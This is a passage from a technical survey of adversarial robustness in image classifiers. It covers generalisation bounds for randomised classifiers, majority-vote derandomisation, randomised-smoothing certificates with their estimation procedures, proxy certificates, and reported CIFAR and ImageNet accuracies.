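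$$\sqrt{\frac{I(S; W)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 50{,}000$ and mutual information of 1,000 nats, the bound is 0.10. It suits randomised training because a deterministic algorithm with continuous weights can have infinite mutual information.

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) applies this idea to networks trained on attacked images with noise added to the network weights. Its bound covers a weighted combination of the errors on clean and attacked data, and falls as the weights contain less information about the losses on both. The paper calls its analysis "shallow" and concedes that estimating this information directly is almost impossible in high dimensions, so the bound has no numerical value.

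One can avoid the estimate by making the training algorithm private. *What You See is What You Get* (2022) describes a version that uses conditional mutual information. For each training example, one also draws a second, unused one and measures how well one can tell from the learned weights which of the two the algorithm saw. Under classical differential privacy, the resulting limit on the generalisation gap equals the privacy parameter, so it is uninformative when the parameter is 1 or more.

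In *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, He, Fu and colleagues (2020) apply the same approach to adversarial training. They prove that it satisfies a form of differential privacy and derive a generalisation bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ that does not explicitly depend on the number of weights. The bound weakens as the emphasis on robustness in training increases.

Better estimates would not always help. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) constructs a learning problem in which even the conditional versions do not shrink as the sample grows. No one appears to have demonstrated a mutual-information bound below 1 for an adversarially trained image network.

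### Fixing the random draws in advance

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, describe attacks on noisy classifiers slightly differently. For each image, the attacker chooses a distribution from a given family, and the classifier receives a random draw from it. The *distributional adversarial loss* is the probability of error under the worst distribution in the family, averaged over the data. If the family consists of the Gaussian distributions centred on the allowed attacked images, this loss equals the adversarial risk of a noise-injected network.

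Their generalisation result uses the VC dimension $V$ of the underlying deterministic classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose each image has at most $k$ distributions and there are two labels. To estimate the loss within $\zeta$ for every classifier in the class, it is enough to have on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\zeta^2}\left(V \ln\frac{jk}{\zeta} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

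training images, with $j$ draws from each distribution, where $j$ is of order $\frac{1}{\zeta^2}\ln\frac{1}{\zeta}$. For Gaussian noise, one can use only the cloud around the clean image ($k = 1$) and add the TV limit, which is 0.383 when $\alpha = \sigma$.

This replaces the covering number of the images with the VC dimension $V$ of the networks. For $\zeta = 0.1$, ignoring constants, 50,000 images are enough only if $V$ is below about 65. A class of networks that can fit every labelling of the training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so the result gives no useful bound for such a class.

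Ahmadi and colleagues also show how to make a randomised classifier deterministic. Their method draws random seeds $R_1, \dots, R_t$ once, reuses them for every input $x$, and returns the majority vote of $h(x, R_1), \dots, h(x, R_t)$, where $h(x, R)$ is the randomised classifier's answer with seed $R$. The same input then always gets the same label, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting it repeatedly.

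Suppose the attacker has at most $A$ options per image. For some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1/2, call an image safe if the randomised classifier errs with probability below $1/2 - \lambda$ under every option. The theorem states that

$$t = \frac{100}{\lambda^2}\ln\frac{A}{\delta}$$

seeds are enough for the vote to be right under every attack on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the data, apart from the images that are not safe. This holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the seeds.

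The logarithm comes from summing the error probability over the attack options. For a safe image and one fixed attack option, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the vote is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2\lambda^2 t}$, which falls exponentially with the number of seeds $t$. Summing over $A$ options multiplies this bound by $A$, and a number of seeds proportional to $\ln A$ offsets that factor. The constant 100 is larger than necessary, since $t = (\ln A + 2\ln(1/\delta))/(2\lambda^2)$ is already enough.

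For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem gives about 99,000 seeds against an attacker with 1,000 options, and the sharper count gives 645. If the attacker can shift each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by up to eight whole steps, $A$ is $17^{3072}$ and the two counts rise to 87 million and 435,000. Even the smaller count requires running the network 435,000 times for each prediction, so logarithmic growth in $A$ is not enough to make the method practical against attacks on every pixel.

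The vote can also raise or lower the adversarial risk. If every image has an error probability of 0.2 under its worst attack, the vote removes nearly all of the errors. But for the coin toss between $f_1$ and $f_2$, the vote always gives the output of whichever classifier was drawn more often. The adversarial risk then rises from 3/4 to 1, because all three points have a worst-case error probability of at least 1/2.

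In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Ahmadi and colleagues modified an existing defence that gives three quarters of a network's first-layer filters random weights and redraws them for each prediction. They instead fixed 11 sets of random filters, trained a separate network for each, and took a majority vote. They compared this with one network that votes over 30 fresh draws. All attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

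| Test | 11 networks with fixed filters | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The theorem does not explain these gains, because it assumes one network and far more seeds. Part of the improvement may come from training 11 networks instead of one. The last row is also suspicious. AutoAttack combines four attacks and should normally do more damage than PGD alone, so a higher accuracy under AutoAttack suggests it did not work properly on these voting classifiers.

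### Efficient learning with a proof of robustness

The bounds so far limit the error of a classifier already found, but finding a robust one is a separate problem. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable under attack if the learner may return a classifier outside the class. Their result concerns the number of examples needed and does not give an efficient algorithm in general. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), co-written by Steve Hanneke, gives optimal rates for this kind of learning, according to its title.

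Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give an algorithm for two-label classification and prove guarantees on its accuracy, robustness and running time when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They say a classifier has *boundary profile* $\kappa$ if, for every $r$, an input lies within distance $r$ of the decision boundary with probability at most $\kappa r$. For a flat boundary through the origin, $\kappa$ is about 0.8, so an attack of size 0.1 can change the label of about 8% of inputs.

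Let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest risk of any classifier with profile at most $\kappa$. The labels can be noisy, and $\mathrm{opt}$ need not be zero. The algorithm finds a classifier with risk at most $\mathrm{opt} + \zeta$, and an attack of size $r$ can change this classifier's label on at most a fraction $O(\kappa r)$ of inputs. The running time is $d^{\tilde{O}(\kappa^2/\zeta^2 + \kappa^4 r^2/\zeta^4)}$, which never exceeds $d^{\tilde{O}(\kappa^2/\zeta^4)}$, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. With $\zeta = \kappa r$, the adversarial risk is at most $\mathrm{opt} + O(\kappa r)$.

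| Class of classifiers | Boundary profile $\kappa$ | Running time at most |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean balls | $O(1)$ | $d^{\tilde{O}(1/\zeta^4)}$ |
| Intersections of $k$ half-spaces | $O(\sqrt{\log k})$ | $d^{\tilde{O}(\log k/\zeta^4)}$ |
| Axis-aligned boxes | $O(\sqrt{\log d})$ | $d^{\tilde{O}(\log d/\zeta^4)}$ |
| Any logical combination of $k$ half-spaces | $O(k)$ | $d^{\tilde{O}(k^2/\zeta^4)}$ |
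| Convex sets | $O(d^{1/4})$ | $d^{\tilde{O}(\sqrt{d}/\zeta^4)}$ |

Earlier algorithms learned the same classes by fitting a polynomial to the labels and using its sign as the prediction, but a small attack could change that prediction on many inputs. For example, an attack of size 0.1 can change the sign of the product of 100 coordinates, a polynomial of degree 100, on 99.98% of Gaussian inputs.

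Lange and colleagues fit a polynomial $p(x, a)$, where the extra variable $a$ stands for distance, and predict from $p(x, 0)$. The fit requires, roughly, that $p$ never changes faster with $x$ than it rises with $a$. If an attacked input $y$ is within $r$ of $x$, then along the straight line from $(x, r)$ to $(y, 0)$, any rise in $p$ from the change in $x$ is at most the fall from the change in $a$, so $p(y, 0) \le p(x, r)$. The same argument along the line from $(x, -r)$ gives $p(y, 0) \ge p(x, -r)$. The width $p(x, r) - p(x, -r)$ therefore limits the effect of any such attack, and the algorithm can keep the average width small without searching for attacks. Lange and colleagues credit the idea of the extra variable to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

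To turn the polynomial into labels, one draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and answers "1" if $p(x, 0)$ is at least the threshold. Drawing a new threshold for each prediction would give a randomised classifier that answers "1" with probability $p(x, 0)$ (cut off at 0 and 1), and the width would bound its TV change under attack. The final algorithm is instead deterministic. It fixes a small number of thresholds and divides the input space into regions, each with its own threshold, in proportions that preserve the error and the robustness.

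Lower bounds for a broad family of algorithms suggest that the dependence on $\kappa$ is close to the best possible. The number of steps is still impractical: with $d = 3072$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, an exponent of $\kappa^2/\zeta^2 = 100$ gives about $10^{349}$. The Gaussian assumption also matters. Without any assumption on the data, the learner can need exponentially many examples, again because robust classifiers can memorise widely spaced inputs.

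### The bounds side by side

| Bound | Where the randomness lies | Main assumptions | Reported values below 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering number, Pinot and colleagues | The answer, for each prediction | TV-robust or Rényi-robust classifier | No; uninformative for small $\alpha$ and high $d$ |
| Viallard and colleagues | The model, then a majority vote | Two labels, perturbations from a chosen distribution | Yes, 0.065 on MNIST 1 against 7, for the averaged risk |
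| Mustafa and colleagues | The weights and the image noise | $\ell_2$ attacks, label from a vote over noisy images | Yes, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Xiao and colleagues | The weights, in the proof only | Feedforward ReLU network, inputs of limited length | No, about $6 \times 10^{10}$ on CIFAR-10 |
| Jin and colleagues (2025) | The weights and the image noise, then a majority vote | As for Xiao and colleagues, with two labels | No value given |
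| *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* | The weights | Low mutual information with the losses | No, the information is too hard to estimate |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | The image noise, or seeds fixed in advance | Two labels, finite VC dimension | Order of growth only |
| Lange and colleagues | A threshold, fixed by the end of training | Two labels, Gaussian inputs | Order of growth only |

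## Taking the most likely answer: the link to randomised smoothing

A defender can make a randomised classifier deterministic by returning its most probable label instead of drawing one. Pinot and colleagues write the result as

$$h_{\mathrm{rob}}(x) = \arg\max_{k}\ m(x)_k.$$

$h_{\mathrm{rob}}$ then always gives the same image the same label. When $m$ adds Gaussian noise and applies a fixed network, $h_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is randomised smoothing. For the cat picture with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the randomised classifier errs on 30% of draws and $h_{\mathrm{rob}}$ never errs. For a picture whose correct label has probability 0.4 and a wrong one 0.6, taking the most likely label raises the error from 60% to 100%.

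Like any deterministic classifier, $h_{\mathrm{rob}}$ cannot be TV-robust with $\epsilon < 1$ unless it gives every image the same label. It can still be provably stable around images where the top label has a clear lead, so its guarantees are given separately for each image.

### Mode preservation

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the largest and second-largest probabilities in $m(x)$. If $m$ is $(\alpha, \epsilon)$-robust in TV and $p_1 - p_2 > 2\epsilon$, no attack of size $\alpha$ changes the label $h_{\mathrm{rob}}(x)$. Pinot and colleagues call this *mode preservation*, where the mode is the most likely label.

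The proof uses the fact that an attack changes the probability of any event, including the choice of a particular label, by at most $\epsilon$. The top label therefore keeps at least $p_1 - \epsilon$, and every other label reaches at most $p_2 + \epsilon$, which is smaller because the lead $p_1 - p_2$ exceeds $2\epsilon$. The original statement also allows a lead of exactly $2\epsilon$, but then an attack could produce a tie. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, it could turn (0.6, 0.4) into (0.5, 0.5).

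The cat picture has a lead of 0.5, so its label is safe if $\epsilon$ is below 0.25. For Gaussian noise with $\alpha = \sigma$, $\epsilon$ is 0.383, so the lead must exceed 0.766 for the label to be safe.

So the adversarial gap of $h_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at most the share of data that it gets right with a lead of $2\epsilon$ or less. The 2021 preprint states this inequality for the randomised classifier $m$, for which it is false. Suppose $m$ gives the correct label probability 0.95 on every image and an attack can lower this to 0.85. Then $\epsilon = 0.1$ and every lead is at least 0.9, so the bound is zero, but the adversarial gap of $m$ is 0.1.

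Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attacker can change the label only where the classifier is "already inaccurate". The error rate that counts as inaccurate depends on $\epsilon$. With two labels and $\epsilon = 0.383$, a correctly labelled image is exposed if a single draw gets it wrong more than 11.7% of the time.

The Rényi version uses the multiplicative bound from the section on accuracy, which says that a probability $q$ can rise to at most $(e^\epsilon q)^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. Applied to the second label, this limits its rise. Applied in the other direction, from the attacked image back to the original, it shows that the top label keeps at least $e^{-\epsilon}p_1^{\beta/(\beta-1)}$. The label is therefore safe if

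$$p_1^{\frac{\beta}{\beta-1}} > e^{\left(2 - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)\epsilon}\ p_2^{\frac{\beta-1}{\beta}}.$$

At infinite order the condition becomes $p_1 > e^{2\epsilon}p_2$.

### The Gaussian certificate

A certificate for one image is a *certified radius*, a distance within which no attack changes the label. Putting the Gaussian TV formula into mode preservation gives the radius

$$2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_1 - p_2}{4}\right).$$

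For $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the certified radius is $2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.7)$, or $1.05\sigma$. The lead $p_1 - p_2$ cannot exceed 1, so the TV argument cannot certify a radius above $1.35\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues obtain a larger radius from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which earlier gave the best bound on the adversarial risk under Gaussian noise. They apply it once to the top label and once to each rival. After an attack of length $\alpha$, the top label has probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \alpha/\sigma)$ and any rival has at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2) + \alpha/\sigma)$. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, the top label stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \alpha/\sigma > \Phi^{-1}(p_2) + \alpha/\sigma$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives the radius

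$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this is $1.28\sigma$. The TV argument gives a smaller value because it subtracts the full $\epsilon$ from the top label's probability, but an attack can reduce that probability by $\epsilon$ only if it starts at $\Phi(\alpha/2\sigma)$. At $\alpha = 1.05\sigma$, the TV argument allows a tie at 0.5 each, but in the actual worst case the probabilities are 0.59 and 0.41.

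No larger radius can be certified from $p_1$, $p_2$ and $\sigma$ alone. To prove this, Cohen and colleagues construct, for any attack direction, a network that divides the space with two flat boundaries perpendicular to that direction. The region on the near side has probability $p_1$ and gets the top label, the region on the far side has probability $p_2$ and gets the rival label, and the region between them gets other labels. This network attains both worst cases at once, so any attack longer than $R$ in that direction makes the rival label more likely than the top label. The certifiable perturbations therefore form exactly an $\ell_2$ ball.

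For a linear two-label network, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. If an image lies 0.6 from the boundary and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability $\Phi(1.2)$, and the formula gives a radius of $0.5 \times 1.2 = 0.6$. Smoothing changes none of this network's labels. For a curved boundary, the true radius may be larger than $R$, and Ettedgui and colleagues use this gap.

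The radius does not depend directly on the number of pixels, but a classifier can tolerate more noise on larger images because it can average neighbouring pixels. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise with the same labels, which doubles the radius. An attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount is also twice as long on the larger image, so the protection per pixel stays the same.

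### How the certificates improved

The first certificate of this kind came from differential privacy. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, the noise ensures that an allowed attack changes the probability of any event from $q$ to at most $e^{\varepsilon}q + \delta$, for two privacy parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Applying this to the top label and to its rivals gives the condition

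$$p_1 > e^{2\varepsilon}p_2 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the privacy condition is TV-robustness with parameter $\delta$, and the inequality becomes $p_1 > p_2 + 2\delta$. Mode preservation is thus a special case of the older result. PixelDP, the method in that paper, nevertheless certified much less than $1.05\sigma$, because it relied on a standard but loose privacy formula for Gaussian noise. For 0.9 and 0.1 that formula gives only $0.39\sigma$. (PixelDP also averages the network's scores instead of counting labels, but the condition is the same.)

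Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy formula with the Rényi divergence. They asked how far a distribution must move before a different label can come out on top. The cheapest way is to make the top two labels equal, and the divergence of order $\beta$ is then at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - p_1 - p_2 + 2\left(\frac{p_1^{1-\beta} + p_2^{1-\beta}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}\right).$$

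An attack of length $\alpha$ changes the output distribution by a Rényi divergence of at most $\beta\alpha^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\beta$ is the order. If this is less than the divergence needed to change the most likely label, the label cannot change. When the top two labels have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice of $\beta$ guarantees the label against attacks of length up to $1.03\sigma$. The Rényi version of mode preservation uses the same divergence but guarantees only $0.79\sigma$, because it bounds each label's probability separately and the two worst cases may not be possible together.

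The table gives the radius in units of $\sigma$ for three pairs of probabilities, with the best order or privacy parameter in each case.

| Argument | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Rényi, label by label | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.25 |
| Rényi, whole distribution | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Total variation | 0.64 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Neyman-Pearson | 0.68 | 1.28 | 2.33 |

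TV gives a stronger guarantee than the Rényi divergence when the top label has a moderate lead, and a weaker one when that label's probability is close to 1. Neyman-Pearson always gives the strongest guarantee, because no valid argument from the same information can improve on it.

For Laplace noise of scale $b$ against an $\ell_1$ attacker, Li and colleagues use the same approach to derive the radius $-b\ln(1 - p_1 + p_2)$. When $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, this is $1.61b$, compared with $1.10b$ from the condition $p_1 > e^{2\epsilon}p_2$. They cite a proof that their radius is the best possible with two labels.

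All of these results have the same form, which *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) makes explicit. The label stays the same if the distance between the noise distributions with and without the attack is less than a threshold that depends on the label's probability. With two labels, the TV threshold is $p_1 - 1/2$. For the Neyman-Pearson certificate, the distance is the length of the attack divided by $\sigma$, and the threshold is $\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$.

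### Adding the network's own Lipschitz constant

Improving on the Neyman-Pearson radius requires more information about the network. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses a limit $L$ on how much each of the network's scores can change per unit of distance. The scores must be graded, because a hard choice of label jumps at the boundary and has no such limit.

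Consider a score between 0 and 1, averaged over the noise. Averaging cannot make the score change faster than $L$, and the noise alone limits the rate to $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.4/\sigma$. Delattre and colleagues prove a limit that is smaller than both:

$$L\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{1}{2L\sigma}\right) - 1\right).$$

The worst case is a score that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a distance of $1/L$ and is flat on either side. At the middle of this ramp, the averaged score changes at rate $L$ times the probability that the noisy input lands on the ramp, which is the expression above.

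The gain is largest when the two separate limits are equal. The combined limit is then 0.79 times either one, and the certified radius is about 26% larger. The gain almost disappears for a steep network. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $L = 5$, the combined limit is less than 1% below the limit from noise alone.

This does not always beat the Neyman-Pearson certificate of Cohen and colleagues, because a radius based on a maximum rate of change starts from a lower value. For averaged scores of 0.9 and 0.1, that radius is $1.00\sigma$ from the noise alone and $1.27\sigma$ with the full 26% gain, just short of the Neyman-Pearson radius of $1.28\sigma$. For scores of 0.6 and 0.4, it rises from $0.25\sigma$ to $0.32\sigma$, while the Neyman-Pearson radius is $0.25\sigma$. Information about $L$ therefore helps most on images where the classifier is unsure.

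On CIFAR-10, Delattre and colleagues tested a network whose design guarantees $L = 5$, with scores scaled so that the two limits were equal. At radius 0.25, the combined limit certified 39% of the test images, against 28% for noise alone and 27% for the Lipschitz constant alone. All three figures use radii based on the rate of change, so they do not show an improvement over the Neyman-Pearson certificate. The purely Lipschitz method took 0.004 seconds per image and the two smoothing methods took 0.9 seconds, because smoothing runs the network many times.

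### Estimating the probabilities, and abstaining

The formulas for the radius assume that $p_1$ and $p_2$ are known. Nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network, so we must estimate them by running the network on many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting a label and another, which takes more computation, for certifying it.

To predict, the procedure labels $n$ noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most frequent labels. It abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced the split, and otherwise returns the more frequent label. With a failure probability of 0.1% and 100 copies that all get one of two labels, the split must be at least 67 to 33 for it to return a label. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, the procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from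 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

Certifying an image takes more steps:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit $\underline{p}$ for the candidate's probability, using the exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is above 1/2, return the label and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise abstain.

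The fresh copies matter because the label was chosen for its high count, so estimating its probability from that count would give too high a value. With probability at least 99.9%, the procedure either abstains or returns a correct certificate. On the hardware of the time, each certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on that label's probability is only $0.001^{1/n}$.

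| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Confidence limit on $p_1$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | $1.50\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | $2.46\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | $3.20\sigma$ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | $3.81\sigma$ |

Step 4 simplifies the calculation by assigning all the remaining probability to one rival label, so $p_2 = 1 - \underline{p}$. For the cat picture, this reduces the radius from $0.68\sigma$ to $0.52\sigma$, even with perfect estimates. Delattre and colleagues found that the simplification reduces the radius more at high noise levels, where the probabilities are spread more evenly over the labels.

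They also reduce the sampling error by averaging graded scores. A hard label contributes 0 or 1 to the average, so its variance is high when the network is unsure. The variance of a graded score is at most $\sigma^2L^2$, and a confidence interval based on Bernstein's inequality is narrower when the observed variance is low. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, the margin of error is 0.021 for a variance of 0.25 and 0.006 for a variance of 0.01.

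An attacker can also try to make the classifier abstain. Near the edge of the certified radius, an attack may lower the top label's probability to just above one half. The smoothed label stays the same, but the prediction procedure will usually abstain because the top label's lead is too small to detect reliably. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a set margin.

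### One noisy pass or many

A randomised classifier needs one pass through the network per answer. Its guaranteed accuracy is an average over the data, so there is no need to estimate $m(x)$ for individual images. Pinot and colleagues ran each test image through the network once and found that the accuracy over the whole test set was stable. However, a single answer has no certificate and may differ on the next run.

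Li and colleagues blur this distinction when they say in their algorithm that a single noisy pass is enough if only the label is needed, not the radius. Their theorem concerns the most probable label, but a single pass returns a random one. If the top label has probability 0.9, a single pass returns a different label one time in ten, even without an attack. Used this way, the algorithm is a randomised classifier, so the guarantees for randomised classifiers apply instead.

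The two methods also respond differently as attacks get stronger. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one for an image has probability 0.9. The table compares the guarantees for this image, ignoring sampling error.

| Attack size | One random answer: chance of being right | Most probable label |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | Right |
| $\sigma$ | At least 61% | Right |
| $1.5\sigma$ | At least 41% | No guarantee |
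| $2\sigma$ | At least 24% | No guarantee |

Both methods need a network that labels noisy images well. Ordinary networks do not, because in high dimensions noise moves almost every image far from anything in their training set. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained with the same noise they used for smoothing. Certified accuracy fell when the training and smoothing noise levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

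### Proxy certificates

A newer method replaces most of the noisy passes with a calibrated threshold. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call the result a *proxy certificate*. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves the label if its score exceeds a threshold. Before deployment, the defender sets the threshold as follows:

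1. Collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images like those the system will receive.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each image. An approval can be false only if this certificate fails.
3. Run the proxy once on each image, with fresh noise.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of the images that the full certificate rejected.

The limit in step 4 must allow for attacks that raise the chance of approval. For a target false-approval rate of 5% and attacks of size $\alpha$, the limit is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \alpha/\sigma)$. If the average approval rate is at this limit, an attack can raise it to at most 5%, by the concavity argument used earlier to bound the adversarial risk of a noisy network.

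With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.14$, the limit is 2.7%. After a small correction for the finite sample, the proxy may approve up to 12 rejected images out of 500. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it may approve only one. At $\alpha = 0.75$, even zero approvals out of 500 are not enough evidence, and the defender would need about 1,200 calibration images before the proxy could approve anything.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compared the proxy with the full certificate on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 network and $\sigma = 0.5$:

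| Attack size | Images certified, full smoothing | Images approved by the proxy | Measured false approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | None | None |

The full certificate takes 2,000 passes per image. The proxy takes one, but choosing the label still takes a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51. A defender can also run the proxy first and then run the full certificate only on images that the proxy rejects. At $\alpha = 0.14$ this took 829 passes per image on average and approved 72.4% of images, 2.3 points more than full smoothing because of the proxy's false approvals.

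Running more noisy passes during calibration extends the range. With 20,000 passes per calibration image, a larger vision network could approve 38.9% of images at $\alpha = 0.75$, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate. The defender runs these calibration passes only once, before deployment.

The proxy requires less computation, but its guarantee is *marginal*. An ordinary smoothing certificate guarantees that no attack within the radius changes the label of this particular image, with a small probability of error from sampling. The proxy guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images will have a changed label and still be approved. The approval may be wrong for a given image, and the rate may be higher in some classes than in others. The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for an unlucky set can exceed it. In one test without any attack, the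 measured rate was 5.8%.

The 5% is a share of all images, including those the proxy rejects. If the proxy approves 29% of images, the guarantee alone allows about one approval in six to be false, although the measured share at $\alpha = 0.5$ was below one in a hundred. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker can alter images but cannot choose which ones arrive, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for images that the proxy wrongly approves and submits only those. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore recommend the method for tasks where some errors are acceptable, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

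Their variant that needs the least computation also drops the vote. A single noisy pass produces both the label and the score used to decide whether to approve it, so the system is a randomised classifier that can abstain. Calibration no longer needs the full certificate, because it compares the noisy label with the network's label on the clean image. The 5% limit then applies to noisy labels that are approved despite differing from the clean label.

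## Guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

In 2022, Pinot and colleagues tested noise injection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes instead of ten. They used a WideResNet-28-10, an image network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, and trained it for 200 passes through the training images. They added Gaussian noise to every image during training and testing. They ran each test image through the network once, with a single draw of noise.

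Their main result for CIFAR-10 is an accuracy of over 0.82 without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 under any $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5. They consider the guarantee insufficient for attacks larger than 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and larger than 0.3 on CIFAR-100. In their abstract, they call the accuracy of 0.82 "state-of-the-art", but the same architecture reached 0.958 without noise.

The 2022 paper plots accuracy against the noise level but doesn't list the values. Pinot and colleagues listed these for the same architecture in the supplement to their 2019 paper. The guaranteed accuracies below follow from those values and the TV bound, and are set to 0 wherever the bound is negative.

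| $\sigma$ | CIFAR-10, no attack | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | CIFAR-100, no attack | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Guaranteed, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.958 | 0 | 0 | 0.791 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.954 | 0 | 0 | 0.790 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.931 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.726 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.913 | 0.366 | 0.124 | 0.689 | 0.142 | 0 |
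| 0.32 | 0.876 | 0.515 | 0.311 | 0.627 | 0.266 | 0.062 |
| 0.50 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 0.441 | 0.553 | 0.317 | 0.170 |

The TV limit is the same for both datasets, so the guarantee is lower on CIFAR-100 only because the network makes more mistakes there even before an attack. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the difference in accuracy is 27 points, with or without an attack.

The limits of 0.5 and 0.3 also depend on the noise levels tried. At both attack sizes, the guarantee is still rising at $\sigma = 0.5$, the strongest noise in the table. With $\sigma = 0.7$, the TV limit for $\alpha = 0.5$ would be 0.279, so a CIFAR-10 network with accuracy above 0.72 at that noise level would improve on the guaranteed accuracy of 0.441.

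In 2019 they also added noise after the first layer instead of to the image, and accuracy was still 0.886 at $\sigma = 2$. The guarantee depends on how much the first layer can amplify an attack. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the guaranteed accuracy is 0.787 if the layer does not amplify the attack, 0.503 if it amplifies it fourfold and 0.203 if eightfold.

### Checking the figure of 0.45

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the TV bound gives 0.824 − 0.383 = 0.441, slightly less than the reported 0.45. The difference may be due to rounding. A retrained network with an accuracy of 0.828 would also be "over 0.82", and its guarantee would be 0.445, which rounds to 0.45.

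Another possible explanation is that Pinot and colleagues computed the entropy bound with a misprinted formula. For each attack size, they plotted the better of the TV bound and the entropy bound, estimating the entropy with 10,000 simulations. The correct entropy bound cannot exceed 0.431 here, but the formula they print for this plot repeats the misprint in their theorem, with $\sigma$ in place of $\sigma^2$. With that formula, the entropy bound would reach 0.45 once the average of $e^{-H}$ is about 0.80. The headline figure holds either way, because the Neyman-Pearson bound gives 0.472 for an accuracy of 0.824.

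### A test set instead of a generalisation bound

The guarantee combines the accuracy measured on 10,000 test images with the bound on the adversarial gap. The test images were not used in training, so the accuracy on them estimates the true risk directly. The guarantee would need a generalisation bound only if it relied on the training images alone. It therefore does not use the covering-number bound, which is above 1 for $\alpha = \sigma$ and would contribute nothing.

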